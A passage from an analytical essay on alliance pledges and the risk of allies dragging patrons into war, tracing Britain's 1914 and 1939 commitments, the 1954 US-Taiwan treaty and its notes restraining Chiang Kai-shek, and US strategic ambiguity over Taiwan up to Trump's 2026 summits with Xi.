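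Mombauer nevertheless concludes that a clear warning would have made no difference. Germany's leaders would have liked Britain to stay out, she argues, but they went ahead despite plenty of signs that it would not. They feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, and they thought Britain could do little on land. In 1911 Kaiser Wilhelm II had asked the British what use it would be to land 50,000 men on the continent. In a memorandum that Brigham Young University reproduces, Lichnowsky blamed his own government for encouraging Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and rejecting British mediation.

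Her argument is persuasive about the last days of July, when Germany would have had to back down in public. It is less certain for early July. If German leaders kept hoping for British neutrality, as Mombauer also says, an earlier and firmer warning might have made some of them more cautious about backing Austria-Hungary.

But Grey had no authority to give that warning. Lord Lansdowne, his predecessor, believed that an explicit statement might have averted war, but accepted that the cabinet would not have supported one. If Grey had spoken anyway and the cabinet had disowned him, Germany would have had more reason to expect British neutrality.

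Grey's defenders can also point to a real risk that a firm promise would have made France and Russia bolder, but ambiguity did not restrain them much. Russia mobilised before Britain had decided whether to fight, and France did not hold Russia back when Britain asked it to. Crawford himself finds that British policy had no discernible effect on Russia or Austria-Hungary, because the British army could do nothing in the east in a short war. For the same reason, a British promise might not have made Russia much bolder.

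### The guarantee to Poland

On 31 March 1939, two weeks after German troops occupied Prague, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain announced a guarantee to Poland. According to the UK parliamentary record, it covered any action that "clearly threatened Polish independence" and that the Polish government "accordingly considered it vital to resist" with its own forces. Britain would then feel "bound at once" to give Poland all the support it could. France took the same position. Chamberlain presented the guarantee as an interim measure while he consulted other governments, including the Soviet Union.

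The guarantee thus gave Poland much of the control over when Britain would go to war. It covered threats short of invasion, whether or not Poland had provoked them. The one check on Polish recklessness was that Poland had to fight as well. The word "clearly" gave Britain some room to dispute a Polish claim, but only while its ally was already fighting.

The guarantee was an abrupt change of policy. Foreign Office historians explain in *What's the context?* (2019) that London had heard rumours of German moves against Poland, Romania and the Netherlands, and that British public opinion had turned against appeasement. The military chiefs advised that if Britain had to fight Germany, it was better to do so alongside France and Poland. Restraining Poland was not a central concern in this account.

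The government seems to have had second thoughts almost at once. On 1 April *The Times*, as quoted by a newspaper in the Papers Past archive, wrote that Britain had not undertaken to defend "every inch" of Poland's frontiers, because the key word was independence and not "integrity". Offstein argues in a thesis on the guarantee that the government prompted the editorial after German protests, to narrow its commitment, but that public opinion prevented this. Another newspaper in Papers Past wrote on 3 April that such implied reservations would become meaningless in a crisis.

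The distinction mattered because of Danzig, a port under League of Nations supervision that Germany wanted back. WW2DB's *No. 35* records Chamberlain telling Parliament that the city was almost wholly German, but that another power there could block Poland's access to the sea. A German takeover of Danzig could therefore threaten Polish independence without touching Polish territory. In May an MP asked whether Britain would have to fight if Poland resisted a claim that London thought "not unreasonable". R. A. Butler, the minister who replied, said he had nothing to add to Chamberlain's statements (UK Parliament, 1939).

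### Polish bargaining and Hitler's response

On 26 March, before Britain gave its guarantee, Poland rejected Germany's demands for Danzig and for a road and railway across Polish territory. The guarantee therefore cannot have caused the refusal, though it may have created some moral hazard by making Poland more confident in it. Poland made no concession over Danzig afterwards, but it also had good reason to distrust a settlement with Hitler, who had taken the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia by agreement in 1938 and then occupied Prague.

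Letting Poland decide when Britain's pledge took effect was less dangerous than the wording suggests, because Poland was not using British support to demand anything new from Germany. The Auckland Star's *Danzig Parleys Not Ruled Out* (1939) reported a complaint that Poland owed Britain nothing in return, but Poland made a matching promise when the Polish foreign minister visited London the following week.

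The guarantee did not make Hitler give up his claims. At the end of April he denounced Germany's naval agreement with Britain and its non-aggression pact with Poland. The French government later wrote in *The French Yellow Book*, a collection of documents available from All World Wars, that his speech of 28 April plainly showed that Poland was his next target. Hitler had already ordered his generals to prepare an attack.

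In August 1939 Chamberlain tried to avoid repeating Grey's supposed mistake. He wrote to Hitler that people blamed the catastrophe of 1914 on Britain's failure to make its position clear, and that there would be no such misunderstanding this time. Hitler's reply of 23 August, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, claimed that Germany had never sought conflict with England. It also accused Britain of encouraging Polish violence against Germans by promising Poland help whatever the cause of the conflict. Hitler was blaming others for the crisis, so he had an obvious motive for presenting Poland as an emboldened ally.

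Britain and Poland signed a formal alliance on 25 August. Hitler then postponed an attack planned for the next day, partly because Italy had told him it was not ready to fight. The delay suggests that British firmness still had some influence on him, but he invaded on 1 September.

A clear promise could not overcome doubts about whether Britain would keep it or what Britain could do for Poland. Britain and France had abandoned Czechoslovakia less than a year earlier, and neither could easily get an army to Poland. The Soviet Union, the one great power that could, had signed a pact with Germany on 23 August.

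One practical advantage of the open-ended trigger was that it applied no matter who had fired first. Germany staged border incidents, including a faked attack on a German radio station, to make Poland look like the aggressor. Under a conditional pledge, Britain might have had to investigate these incidents before it could act.

Britain declared war on 3 September. Henderson's *A Fatal Guarantee* quotes William Strang, a Foreign Office official, as later saying of the guarantee that "it was in virtue of this that we went to war". The promise therefore influenced British policy, but this was not entrapment in the strict sense, because Poland had not provoked the invasion and Britain's military chiefs had wanted Poland as a partner in a war they thought Britain might have to fight anyway.

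### Why two wars cannot settle the question

The guarantee of 1939 shows that a firm promise does not always deter, and the Moroccan crises show that an uncertain commitment does not always end in war. Neither world war shows which kind of pledge is better on average, because the two cases differ in much besides wording, including the aims of Germany's leaders, the position of Russia and the state of British public opinion. To blame the wording in either case, one would have to know what Germany would have done if Britain had made a different pledge.

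Both cases are also prominent because war followed. A pledge that works may leave no crisis to study, since the adversary makes no demand and the ally provokes nobody. If Germany's leaders were ready to fight in both years, the two wars are little evidence of how either pledge would affect an undecided adversary.

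## The 1954 treaty between the United States and Taiwan

In December 1954 the United States promised to defend Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan. It deliberately left open whether it would also fight for several smaller islands that Chiang held, and it made him agree not to attack the Chinese mainland without its consent.

### The islands off the coast

Chiang's Nationalists lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan, which Americans then called Formosa. They also kept the nearby Pescadores and some small islands just off the mainland. These included Quemoy and Matsu, opposite Taiwan, and the Tachens, about 200 miles to the north. Chiang and Mao Zedong, the Communist leader in Beijing, each claimed to head the rightful government of all China.

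A conditional pledge would have worked badly for these islands. Benson points out that they were both a base for attacks and a target of them, so an outsider would have struggled to tell who had started a fight. Chiang also had a motive to start one. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 221st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reported that the Nationalist foreign minister, George Yeh, had repeatedly told him that his government had no real future without a general war.

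Washington had itself encouraged some of the provocation. The Office of the Historian's *Report by the Secretary of State to the National Security Council*, Dulles's October 1954 review of China policy, listed support for Nationalist "harassing operations" against Communist shipping and some mainland targets, though officials had partly suspended that support. Dulles now wanted a purely defensive arrangement. He argued that if the United States protected Taiwan while Chiang attacked from it, Taiwan would become a "privileged sanctuary". He compared the problem to restraining Syngman Rhee in South Korea.

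The Communists began shelling Quemoy on 3 September 1954. Dulles concluded that month that nobody could hold the island indefinitely without a general war against China, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum Prepared by the Secretary of State*. Chiang's government had been asking for a treaty since December 1953, but Dulles at first advised Chiang to think twice. The US Seventh Fleet already had presidential orders to protect Taiwan, and Dulles was not sure that a president would feel as free to act under a treaty. By late October he favoured one, partly because the orders dated from the Korean War and their legal basis was becoming doubtful.

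### A gap left on purpose

The United States and Taiwan signed the treaty on 2 December. Article 5 repeated the Korean treaty's promise to act against an armed attack, but applied it to attacks on either party's territories in the West Pacific. Article 6 defined the Nationalist territories as Taiwan and the Pescadores, but added "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement" (USC US-China Institute, *Mutual Defense Treaty*, 1954).

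The Nationalists could not extend the treaty area on their own, and the president may not have been able to either. An October memorandum in the State Department files argued that an extension would require the Senate's approval.

Dulles had told the National Security Council on 2 November that the gap was meant to "fuzz up" the text, so that the United States could decide for itself whether an attack on the small islands amounted to an attack on Taiwan, and the Communists would have to guess its decision. He made a similar change to Article 5, replacing "attack on" with "attack directed against".

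Harold Stassen, who ran the American foreign aid agency, argued that if the aim was to calm the area and avoid a general war, Washington should state its position on the islands plainly, even if Chiang then withdrew some of his troops. He thought Washington should not let Chiang station forces where it did not intend to help them. Dulles feared that trying to settle too much at once would hurt Nationalist morale, and he wanted to keep the option of defending the islands if world opinion came to support it. A few days earlier, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given a military reason for vagueness, warning that the Communists could quickly take the islands if they knew the Americans would not help.

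Benson presents the gap as a way to keep Chiang from entrapping the United States. That was partly its purpose, because an open promise to defend Quemoy would have tied American policy to the place where Chiang could most easily start trouble. But Stassen proposed excluding the islands instead, and vagueness was a way to get more deterrence than exclusion would provide.

It was also closer to a bluff than to Benson's probabilistic pledge. At a meeting in Denver in September, President Dwight Eisenhower had indicated that American forces would not defend the islands, and Dulles confirmed on 2 November that this decision still stood. Officials soon changed their minds, but when they drafted the treaty they were hiding a decision not to defend the islands.

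### The notes on Chiang's use of force

The Americans wanted a separate undertaking from Chiang, and on 6 November they gave Yeh a draft protocol to the treaty. McConaughy records in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Office of Chinese Affairs* that Assistant Secretary of State Walter Robertson told Yeh the United States could not sign a treaty that might take it to war through events it did not control. Robertson added that the Chinese civil war was technically still going on and Washington was making a pact with one side.

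Yeh accepted the restraint but objected to making it public. His government had already promised in secret not to take offensive action without American consent, and he pointed out that its forces had waited hours for permission to fire back when the Communists shelled Quemoy in September. But Chiang's government drew much of its support from people who hoped to return to the mainland, and the Nationalist ambassador, Wellington Koo, warned against showing the world "a U.S. leash around the neck of Free China". A protocol would also have had to go before the Nationalist legislature. Yeh offered to put the promise in an exchange of notes instead.

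The two sides then argued over troop movements. The Americans had trained and equipped much of Chiang's army, and they did not want him to strip Taiwan of troops and leave the United States to defend it. Their draft barred him from moving jointly supported forces out of the treaty area without approval. According to McConaughy's record of 16 November, Yeh complained that he would need permission to send five replacement soldiers to Quemoy, an island the United States had not promised to defend. He proposed a looser text that required joint agreement only for a "major operation", but Robertson noted that the text did not define the term.

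The final notes, dated 10 December, appear in the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Defense Treaty with the Republic of China* (1955). They made three points:

- The Nationalists had an inherent right to defend all the territory they controlled, including the small islands.
- Either side's use of force from that territory would be "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was clearly self-defence.
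- Neither side would remove jointly supported forces from Taiwan and the Pescadores if this would "substantially diminish" their defensibility, unless both agreed.

The notes limited what Chiang could do but did not specify what would happen if he broke the agreement. They contained no clause leaving Washington to decide whether to help the Nationalists, although Benson, who calls the notes secret, writes that they gave Washington that choice. The Senate's understanding on Korea had excluded a war that South Korea started. The notes had no similar provision ending American protection if Chiang attacked without permission and the Communists struck back at Taiwan, but a breach would have given Washington a good argument for staying out.

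The notes stayed secret for less than a month. According to McConaughy, Robertson told Yeh on 13 December that the Senate would receive the notes and that they would probably come out during its hearings. He thought open handling would prevent suspicion. Eisenhower sent the treaty to the Senate on 6 January 1955 with the notes attached, and the Senate lifted the secrecy that day and ordered the papers printed. Beijing could then read in the notes that Chiang needed American consent to attack.

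Dulles was pleased with the combination. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, he told Eisenhower that the agreement "stakes out unqualifiedly our interest" in Taiwan and the Pescadores but would not let the Nationalists involve the United States in a war with China. On the day of the signing, he advised, "Let's keep the Reds guessing" about the other islands, according to the diary of Eisenhower's press secretary (Hagerty 1954, *Extracts From the Diary of James C Hagerty*).

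### The Formosa Resolution and the nuclear threats

The Communists soon tested the arrangement by attacking Yijiangshan, a small island near the Tachens, in January 1955. They took it after about three days. On 19 January Dulles proposed that the United States help Chiang evacuate the Tachens and indicate that it intended to hold Quemoy, which was easier to defend from the air. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, The White House, January 19, 1955*, he said it was important to make American intentions clear and keep to them.

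Two days later he had changed his mind and decided that it was best "not to nail the flag to the mast" by naming the islands in public, as Alexander recounts in *Atomic War Over Quemoy*. Eisenhower asked Congress for authority to protect places closely related to Taiwan's defence. He promised in the Office of the Historian's *Message From the President to the Congress, Washington, January 24, 1955* to use that authority only if an attack was recognisably part of, or a definite preliminary to, an attack on Taiwan or the Pescadores. The House agreed by 410 votes to 3, according to EBSCO, and Eisenhower signed the measure on 29 January.

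The Formosa Resolution (U.S. Congress, *Joint Resolution*, 1955) let the president use force "as he deems necessary" to protect Taiwan, the Pescadores, and "related positions and territories of that area now in friendly hands". It therefore allowed him to defend Quemoy without obliging him to.

Chiang protested because he had understood that Washington would publicly announce that it would help defend Quemoy and Matsu. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Washington, January 30, 1955* records his concern at the "seeming reversal". Chiang had thus heard a more encouraging message about these islands than the American public or Beijing had, the opposite of what Snyder recommended.

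American threats to Beijing intensified that spring. Dulles warned in a February speech that if the Communists treated the islands as stepping stones to Taiwan, the United States might do the same and retaliate, according to Time's *Two Islands Apart*. In March Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet.

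Such threats helped make up for the uncertainty, because even a small chance of intervention can deter if the punishment would be terrible enough. Dulles called the approach "deterrence by uncertainty", a phrase Benson quotes from the historians Gordon Chang and He Di. Schelling thought the loophole simply made the threat less credible.

### What happened to the islands

| Islands | American position in public | Outcome |
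|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and the Pescadores | Covered by the treaty | No invasion |
| Yijiangshan | No promise | Communists took it in January 1955 |
| Tachens | Dulles said they were not strategically important and the United States would not protect them | Nationalists evacuated them in February 1955 with American naval help |
| Nanchi Islands | No promise | Nationalists evacuated them in February 1955 without American help |
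| Quemoy and Matsu | The president might defend them | Shelled, but the Nationalists kept them |

The Communists gained islands that Washington had written off or not mentioned, but not those whose defense it had left in doubt, which fits the idea that uncertainty deterred them. But the lost islands were also farther from Taiwan and harder to defend, so they might have fallen first whatever the Americans said. The sea and the Seventh Fleet did much to protect Taiwan itself, because Mao had few means of getting an army across the strait.

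The first crisis ended in the spring, after Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, offered to negotiate. ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, credits both the threat of American force and the talks that followed with ending it. According to the State Department, Dulles told the NATO allies in May that the United States was not committed to defend Quemoy and Matsu unless an attack on them was part of an attack on Taiwan.

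Communist forces began shelling Quemoy again on 23 August 1958. On 4 September, Dulles issued a statement at Newport, Rhode Island, that distinguished the treaty duty to defend Taiwan from the president's power to protect Quemoy and Matsu. He said Eisenhower had not yet decided that force was necessary but would not hesitate if he did (State Department, *The Communist Threat in the Taiwan Area*, 1958). Defense One (2025) treats the statement as a central expression of American deterrence policy. American warships escorted Nationalist supply ships most of the way to Quemoy. Officials considered tactical nuclear strikes on the mainland, but Military Strategy Magazine stresses that Eisenhower never authorised them. American and Chinese diplomats began talks in Warsaw on 15 September, and Beijing reduced the shelling in October.

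### How far the pledge restrained Chiang

Chiang never tried to invade the mainland, but the notes were only one reason. He had made the secret promise before the treaty existed, and in September 1954 his forces had waited for permission to return fire. According to Gleason's record of a National Security Council meeting that month, the council heard that the Nationalists had generally followed American advice in the area. Yeh admitted that his government could not retake the mainland on its own. As with Rhee, the treaty reinforced a restraint that came largely from military weakness and dependence on American supplies.

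Without attacking anyone, Chiang could still make it harder for the Americans to stay out by putting more troops on the small islands. In November 1954 Dulles believed that about a third of the Nationalist forces were already there, and Radford warned that an American guarantee of Taiwan would free Chiang to send more. By mid-March 1955 Chiang reportedly had more than 60,000 troops on Quemoy. The larger the garrison, the more its loss would have weakened Taiwan, which the United States had to defend. The notes had banned only transfers that would seriously weaken Taiwan, and rules about who fires first do not cover this kind of pressure. In the Newport statement Dulles acknowledged that protecting Quemoy and Matsu had become increasingly related to the defence of Taiwan.

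In April 1955 the Americans tried to reverse the build-up by sending Robertson and Radford to Taipei to persuade Chiang to give up the two islands, but he refused. Cutting off his aid might have changed his mind, but Eisenhower had warned in November that Chiang could "quit us cold" if pushed too far. In January Dulles had feared that abandoning all the islands at once might turn the Nationalists against the United States. These remarks count against Benson's claim that Washington did not worry that Chiang would realign. Officials feared that his government might collapse or stop cooperating, though nobody expected him to find another protector. That fear gave him some of the leverage that Zagare and Kilgour attribute to an ally that can realign.

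The second crisis led the Nationalists to make the public promise they had resisted in 1954. After talks with Dulles in October 1958, Chiang renounced force as a means of returning to the mainland, and Dulles said the United States would neither attack the Chinese Communists nor tolerate attacks on them in the strait, as The Harvard Crimson (1958) reported. But in 1962, after famine had weakened China, Chiang again sought American support for an invasion. The Kennedy administration refused and told Beijing through the Warsaw talks that it would not back one. By then Washington was restraining Chiang partly by reassuring Beijing, which it could do without weakening its promise to defend Taiwan.

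### Deterred, or testing the gap?

Many American officials concluded that nuclear threats had stopped Mao from taking Quemoy. Critics of Eisenhower argue that his failure to settle the islands' status invited both crises by giving Mao good reason to find out what the United States would do. Both groups assume that Mao wanted Quemoy and that only doubt about the American response held him back.

Work from Chinese sources makes that less certain. In a 1993 article comparing American and Chinese evidence, Chang and He argue that Mao had no immediate plan to seize Quemoy when he shelled it in 1954, and that he mainly wanted to draw attention to Taiwan and discourage the United States from making a treaty with Chiang. If so, the shelling backfired, because it helped to persuade Dulles that a treaty was needed. Chang and He also think that the United States and China came closer to war than Chinese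 leaders realised, and that luck helped to prevent it. This is a serious criticism of deterrence by uncertainty, because a threat does little to deter an adversary that does not notice the danger it is in.

Mao did take American forces seriously. In August 1954 he ordered his commanders to attack the Tachens only after confirming that no American ships or aircraft were nearby. In December he questioned whether to attack Yijiangshan while the US Navy was exercising in the area. In 1958 he told his gunners to fire on Nationalist supply ships but not on their American escorts. These orders suggest that he wanted to avoid fighting Americans and was willing to attack where they were absent. They are better evidence that nearby ships deterred him than that vague wording did.

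Mao also had reasons for the second crisis that had little to do with the gap. The historian Chen Jian links the shelling of 1958 to the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rapid collectivisation and industrialisation, because a confrontation abroad helped to mobilise the public for it. According to Chen, by October Mao preferred to leave Quemoy and Matsu with Chiang. If the Nationalists lost their last foothold beside the mainland, Taiwan might drift towards permanent separation from China, and the Americans would be rid of a commitment that Beijing could exploit whenever it chose.

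## US strategic ambiguity over Taiwan since 1979

On 1 January 1979 the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to the People's Republic of China, and a year later it ended its 1954 mutual defense treaty with Taiwan. Since then Washington has promised neither to fight for Taiwan nor to stay out. In the 1950s the uncertainty was about whether the United States would defend a few small islands near the mainland, but it now extends to Taiwan itself.

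### What the law requires

The Taiwan Relations Act became law in April 1979. Its main security provisions, in the United States Code's *Taiwan Relations* (2024), deal with arms, military capacity and decision-making:

- The United States "will make available" the weapons and services that Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The president and Congress decide what to supply, "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan".
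- It is American policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion that would endanger Taiwan's security or its social or economic system.
- If such a threat arises, the president must promptly inform Congress, and together they "shall determine" the appropriate action.

The Taiwan Relations Act does not oblige the United States to defend Taiwan, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* points out, so the United States can keep the capacity to resist an attack and still decide not to use it. In this respect the Act is weaker than NATO's Article 5, which requires every member to give an attacked ally some help. But the Act covers more than armed attack, since it treats even a boycott or embargo intended to settle Taiwan's future as a threat to the region's peace.

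The Act also sets no conditions on Taiwan's behaviour. Chiang Kai-shek had agreed in 1954 not to use force without American consent, but the Act contains no similar undertaking and no clause ending arms sales if Taipei provokes a crisis. Presidents and their officials have had to restrain Taiwan themselves.

The Six Assurances date from 1982, when Beijing was pressing Washington to say when it would end arms sales to Taiwan. The Reagan administration would say only that it expected to reduce them gradually, and it made even this pledge to its adversary conditional. In a July cable, which the American Institute in Taiwan (the unofficial American embassy) has published, Under Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger explained that the reductions depended on China's continuing to seek a peaceful solution, and that a more hostile Chinese policy would "invalidate any understanding" about future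 sales.

A second cable, sent on 17 August, contained the assurances for Taiwan. The United States:

- had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales
- had not agreed to consult Beijing on them
- would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing
- had not agreed to revise the Taiwan Relations Act
- had not altered its position on Taiwan's sovereignty
- would not press Taiwan to negotiate.

The Six Assurances were meant to calm Taiwan's fear that Washington would make a deal with Beijing at its expense. None of them concerns fighting, and only those on mediation and pressure are promises about the future. The others record what the United States had not done by August 1982, so a later president could argue that they do not bind him. According to *Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2020), successive administrations kept the exact text classified, which left its content in doubt until the Trump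 administration released it in 2019 and 2020.

### Dual deterrence

Payne (2021) writes in *The Taiwan Question* that Washington has tried to avoid backing Taiwan so strongly that its leaders declare formal independence, which Beijing has threatened to prevent by force, or so weakly that Beijing feels free to attack. The policy, known as dual deterrence, is meant to make Beijing fear American intervention if it attacks and Taipei doubt American help if it provokes the attack.

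American officials have usually treated strategic ambiguity as closer to a conditional pledge than to a purely probabilistic one. After Taiwanese President Lee Teng-hui visited the United States, China held missile tests and exercises near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. When Chinese officials asked what Washington would do in a war, Joseph Nye, then an assistant secretary of defence, told them that neither side knew because it would depend on the circumstances. According to Small Wars Journal, he later explained that the policy discouraged Taipei from "pressing the envelope of independence" and warned Beijing against "any unprovoked attack".

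The word "unprovoked" suggests that American help was more likely if China was at fault. But Washington never defined provocation, and it never promised to fight if China attacked unprovoked or to stay out if Taiwan provoked the attack. This leaves Washington free to judge a crisis that nobody foresaw, but Beijing and Taipei have to guess how it would judge them.

Beijing's threat is similarly vague. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if "major incidents" leading to secession occur, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted. Taipei cannot tell from the law exactly which action would bring an attack, and Beijing could describe many events as provocation.

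ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs Clarity* notes that no statute or executive order establishes strategic ambiguity as formal doctrine, although every president since Nixon has more or less followed it. Presidents can therefore change the policy, or appear to, by answering a reporter's question.

### Bush's promise and his rebuke to Taipei

In April 2001 President George W. Bush told a television interviewer that the United States had an obligation to defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack, and that he would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. The White House later insisted he had said nothing new, but Brookings' *A Need for Ambiguity* called the statement an unquestionable departure from existing policy.

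In a newspaper article quoted in The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* (2020), Joe Biden, then a senator, objected to Bush's statement. He saw "a huge difference" between reserving the right to use force and accepting an obligation in advance, and he did not want Taiwan to be able to draw the United States into a war automatically. Bush and his advisers retreated from the statement, but the Cato Institute's *Going Too Far* warned that this might make little difference, because both China and Taiwan would probably believe Bush had meant what he first said.

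By late 2003 Bush was trying to restrain Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, whose party leaned towards independence. Chen was running for re-election the following March and planned a referendum on the same day about the missiles China had aimed at Taiwan. Beijing feared that this would set a precedent for a vote on independence. On 9 December Bush met the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, at the White House and, with Wen beside him, told reporters that Chen's words and actions suggested he was willing to change the status quo unilaterally, which the United States opposed.

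Chen went ahead with the referendum but softened the questions. Voters were to decide whether Taiwan should buy more anti-missile weapons if China kept its missiles in place, and whether it should seek talks with Beijing. Too few people voted for the result to be valid. Chen narrowly won the election and never declared independence, but he later backed another referendum, on joining the United Nations under the name Taiwan, despite American objections.

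This sequence is consistent with Bush's promise having emboldened Chen, but it is weak evidence for that. Chen had an election to win, and the referendum appealed to his supporters regardless of what Bush had said two years earlier. The rebuke is better evidence about restraint. Bush publicly blamed Chen for the tension without announcing that he would leave Taiwan to fight alone. This embarrassed Chen before an election and hinted that Washington might also blame him for a war. Chen changed the referendum questions in response but still held the vote.

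### Biden's pledges and the corrections

As president, Biden made the kind of promise he had criticised in 2001. He did so four times in just over a year, and each time officials said that American policy had not changed.

| Date | What Biden said | The official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | After describing the duty to respond to an attack on a NATO ally, he added that it was the "same" with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Policy had not changed |
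| October 2021 | Asked whether the United States would defend Taiwan, he said "we have a commitment to do that" | He was not announcing a change |
| May 2022 | Asked whether he would get involved militarily, he said yes | Policy had not changed, and the Act committed Washington to help Taiwan defend itself |
| September 2022 | American forces would defend Taiwan if there were "an unprecedented attack" | Policy had not changed |

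Biden was wrong to suggest that the United States had already committed to defend Taiwan, since the treaty had ended and the Act did not replace it. But the officials who corrected him did not deny that he would send troops. Declared policy remained ambiguous even though Biden, who would make the decision, repeatedly said what he would do. Chinese planners had good reason to give his statements more weight than the corrections, at least while he was in office.

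His statements were also less restrictive towards Taipei than dual deterrence would suggest. In the September interview he said that Taiwan made its own judgements about independence, but that the United States was not encouraging it.

Taiwan's president at the time, Tsai Ing-wen, did not move towards declaring independence formally. This is only weak evidence against the fear that any firm pledge will embolden Taipei, because Tsai had been cautious before Biden spoke and the corrections gave her some reason to doubt him. China did not attack, but it increased its military activity around Taiwan from 2022, especially after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taipei that August. If the pledges had any deterrent effect, it did not extend to pressure short of war.

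### Trump and the arms package

In February 2025 a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether it was his policy that China would never take Taiwan by force while he was in office. According to the Congressional Research Service, he replied, "I never comment on that", and said he did not want to put himself in that position. This was closer to the traditional refusal to answer than Biden's statements had been.

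The Trump administration's formal policy has been conventional. The 2025 National Security Strategy, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (March 2026 edition), made deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch". It also promised to maintain the longstanding declared policy of not supporting any unilateral change to the status quo. In December 2025 the administration announced arms sales to Taiwan worth $11 billion, the largest package ever.

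Trump's comments around his summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 were harder to reconcile with that policy. IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan* reports that Xi asked him directly whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and that Trump said he had answered, "I don't talk about that". Trump also told reporters that only he knew what he would do.

In an interview with Fox News during the visit, Trump gave reasons for staying out of a war over Taiwan. He claimed that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, wanted independence, and said he did not want to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war" because somebody had declared independence. He wanted both Taiwan and China to "cool down". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* quotes another passage in which he said the Taiwanese wanted a war and "figure they have a United States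 behind them". He was in effect accusing Taiwan of trying to entrap the United States. Lai denied that Taiwan wanted to provoke a war by declaring independence, and said that China was the source of the danger.

Trump said in the same interview that he was holding a further $14 billion arms package "in abeyance" and that it was "a very good negotiating chip" with China, according to the August edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). The Taiwan Relations Act makes Taiwan's needs the sole basis for deciding what to sell, so it is hard to see how a sale could properly depend on concessions from Beijing. But the Act sets no deadline for any particular sale, which makes a delay easier to defend than a refusal.

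On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed the sales "in great detail". The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests that this could have set aside the assurance about consulting Beijing, which Trump dismissed as from the distant past. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that "we don't consult with the Chinese on these sales" and that policy on Taiwan had not changed.

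Trump and Xi met again at the White House in September but reportedly did not discuss Taiwan in detail (Chew, 2026, *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*). David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, said that Trump described the sales to Taiwan as routine and asked Xi whether China would like American weapons too (Finley, 2026, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*). Perdue also said that Trump had not changed policy on Taiwan (The Jerusalem Post, *Taipei official*). Taiwan's defence minister said American arms sales were unchanged, although the $14 billion package was still on hold (Newsday, 2026, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*). Analysts interviewed by Focus Taiwan thought Washington might delay the sale until the leaders had finished that year's meetings (*U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026).

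At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan or risk major setbacks in relations, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi warns US of major setbacks in ties*. Chinese state media reported Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. This is the usual American wording, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*, but Beijing would prefer the United States to oppose independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* noted that the White House had not released its own account. The arms package still awaited approval after the meeting. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expected no announcement for at least a month, and thought it might come after Xi's expected visit to Florida for the G20 summit in December (Fakti.bg's *Expert*).

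Trump has not announced a change in policy, and observers who see one are inferring it from his remarks and the delayed arms sale. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says his remarks cast doubt on whether he would intervene even if Beijing was at fault, but warns against reading too much into them because he often does not act on what he says. He did not publicly agree in Beijing to oppose Taiwanese independence or reduce arms sales. He may also not have decided what to do about a war that might never happen.

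### The case for clarity

Matthew Turpin, who worked on China policy in the White House during Trump's first term, argues in a 2026 policy brief for Brookings that ambiguity made sense only under Cold War conditions. In 1982 China was helping the United States against the Soviet Union, and its forces could not have crossed the strait. It now has the world's largest navy and practises attacks on Taiwan. Turpin thinks Chinese leaders will hold back only if they believe that the United States could defeat an attack and would accept the losses involved, and ambiguity weakens their belief that it would accept the losses.

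As China grows stronger, strategic ambiguity can fail even if American intentions do not change. In the earlier example, any chance of intervention between 60% and 80% held back both sides. If a stronger adversary expected to lose only 10 against the defender instead of 40, deterring it would take a chance of about 86%. That is above the 80% limit for restraining the ally, so no chance of intervention would hold back both.

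Turpin also argues that American and Taiwanese forces would fight better together if they planned in detail beforehand, which is difficult when the United States will not say whether it would take part. On Turpin's account, a public commitment would also let American leaders start persuading voters that Taiwan is worth defending.

Other advocates of clarity argue that Taiwan no longer needs restraining. Richard Haass and David Sacks, who proposed "strategic clarity" in 2020, wrote that deterring Taiwan from declaring independence was "no longer a primary concern", according to The Strategist. The likely damage from a war supports their argument, because Taiwan would be the battlefield and its people could suffer terribly even if China failed to win. If Taiwan expects to lose from a war whether or not the US helps, it has no reason to start one, however firm the US promise.

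An ally can provoke a war without wanting one. If a firm American pledge convinced Taiwanese leaders that China would never dare to attack, they might think it safe to adopt a new constitution or hold a referendum on independence. They would be relying on the pledge to prevent a war, but if they had misjudged Beijing, their actions could start one.

### The case for ambiguity

The Heritage Foundation's *Should the USA Maintain Its Policy of Strategic Ambiguity Towards Taiwan?* argues that an unconditional guarantee could strengthen Taiwanese factions that care less about Beijing's warnings. Taiwan's present leaders may be cautious, but those factions might one day govern, so a guarantee that is safe now may not be safe under a later government.

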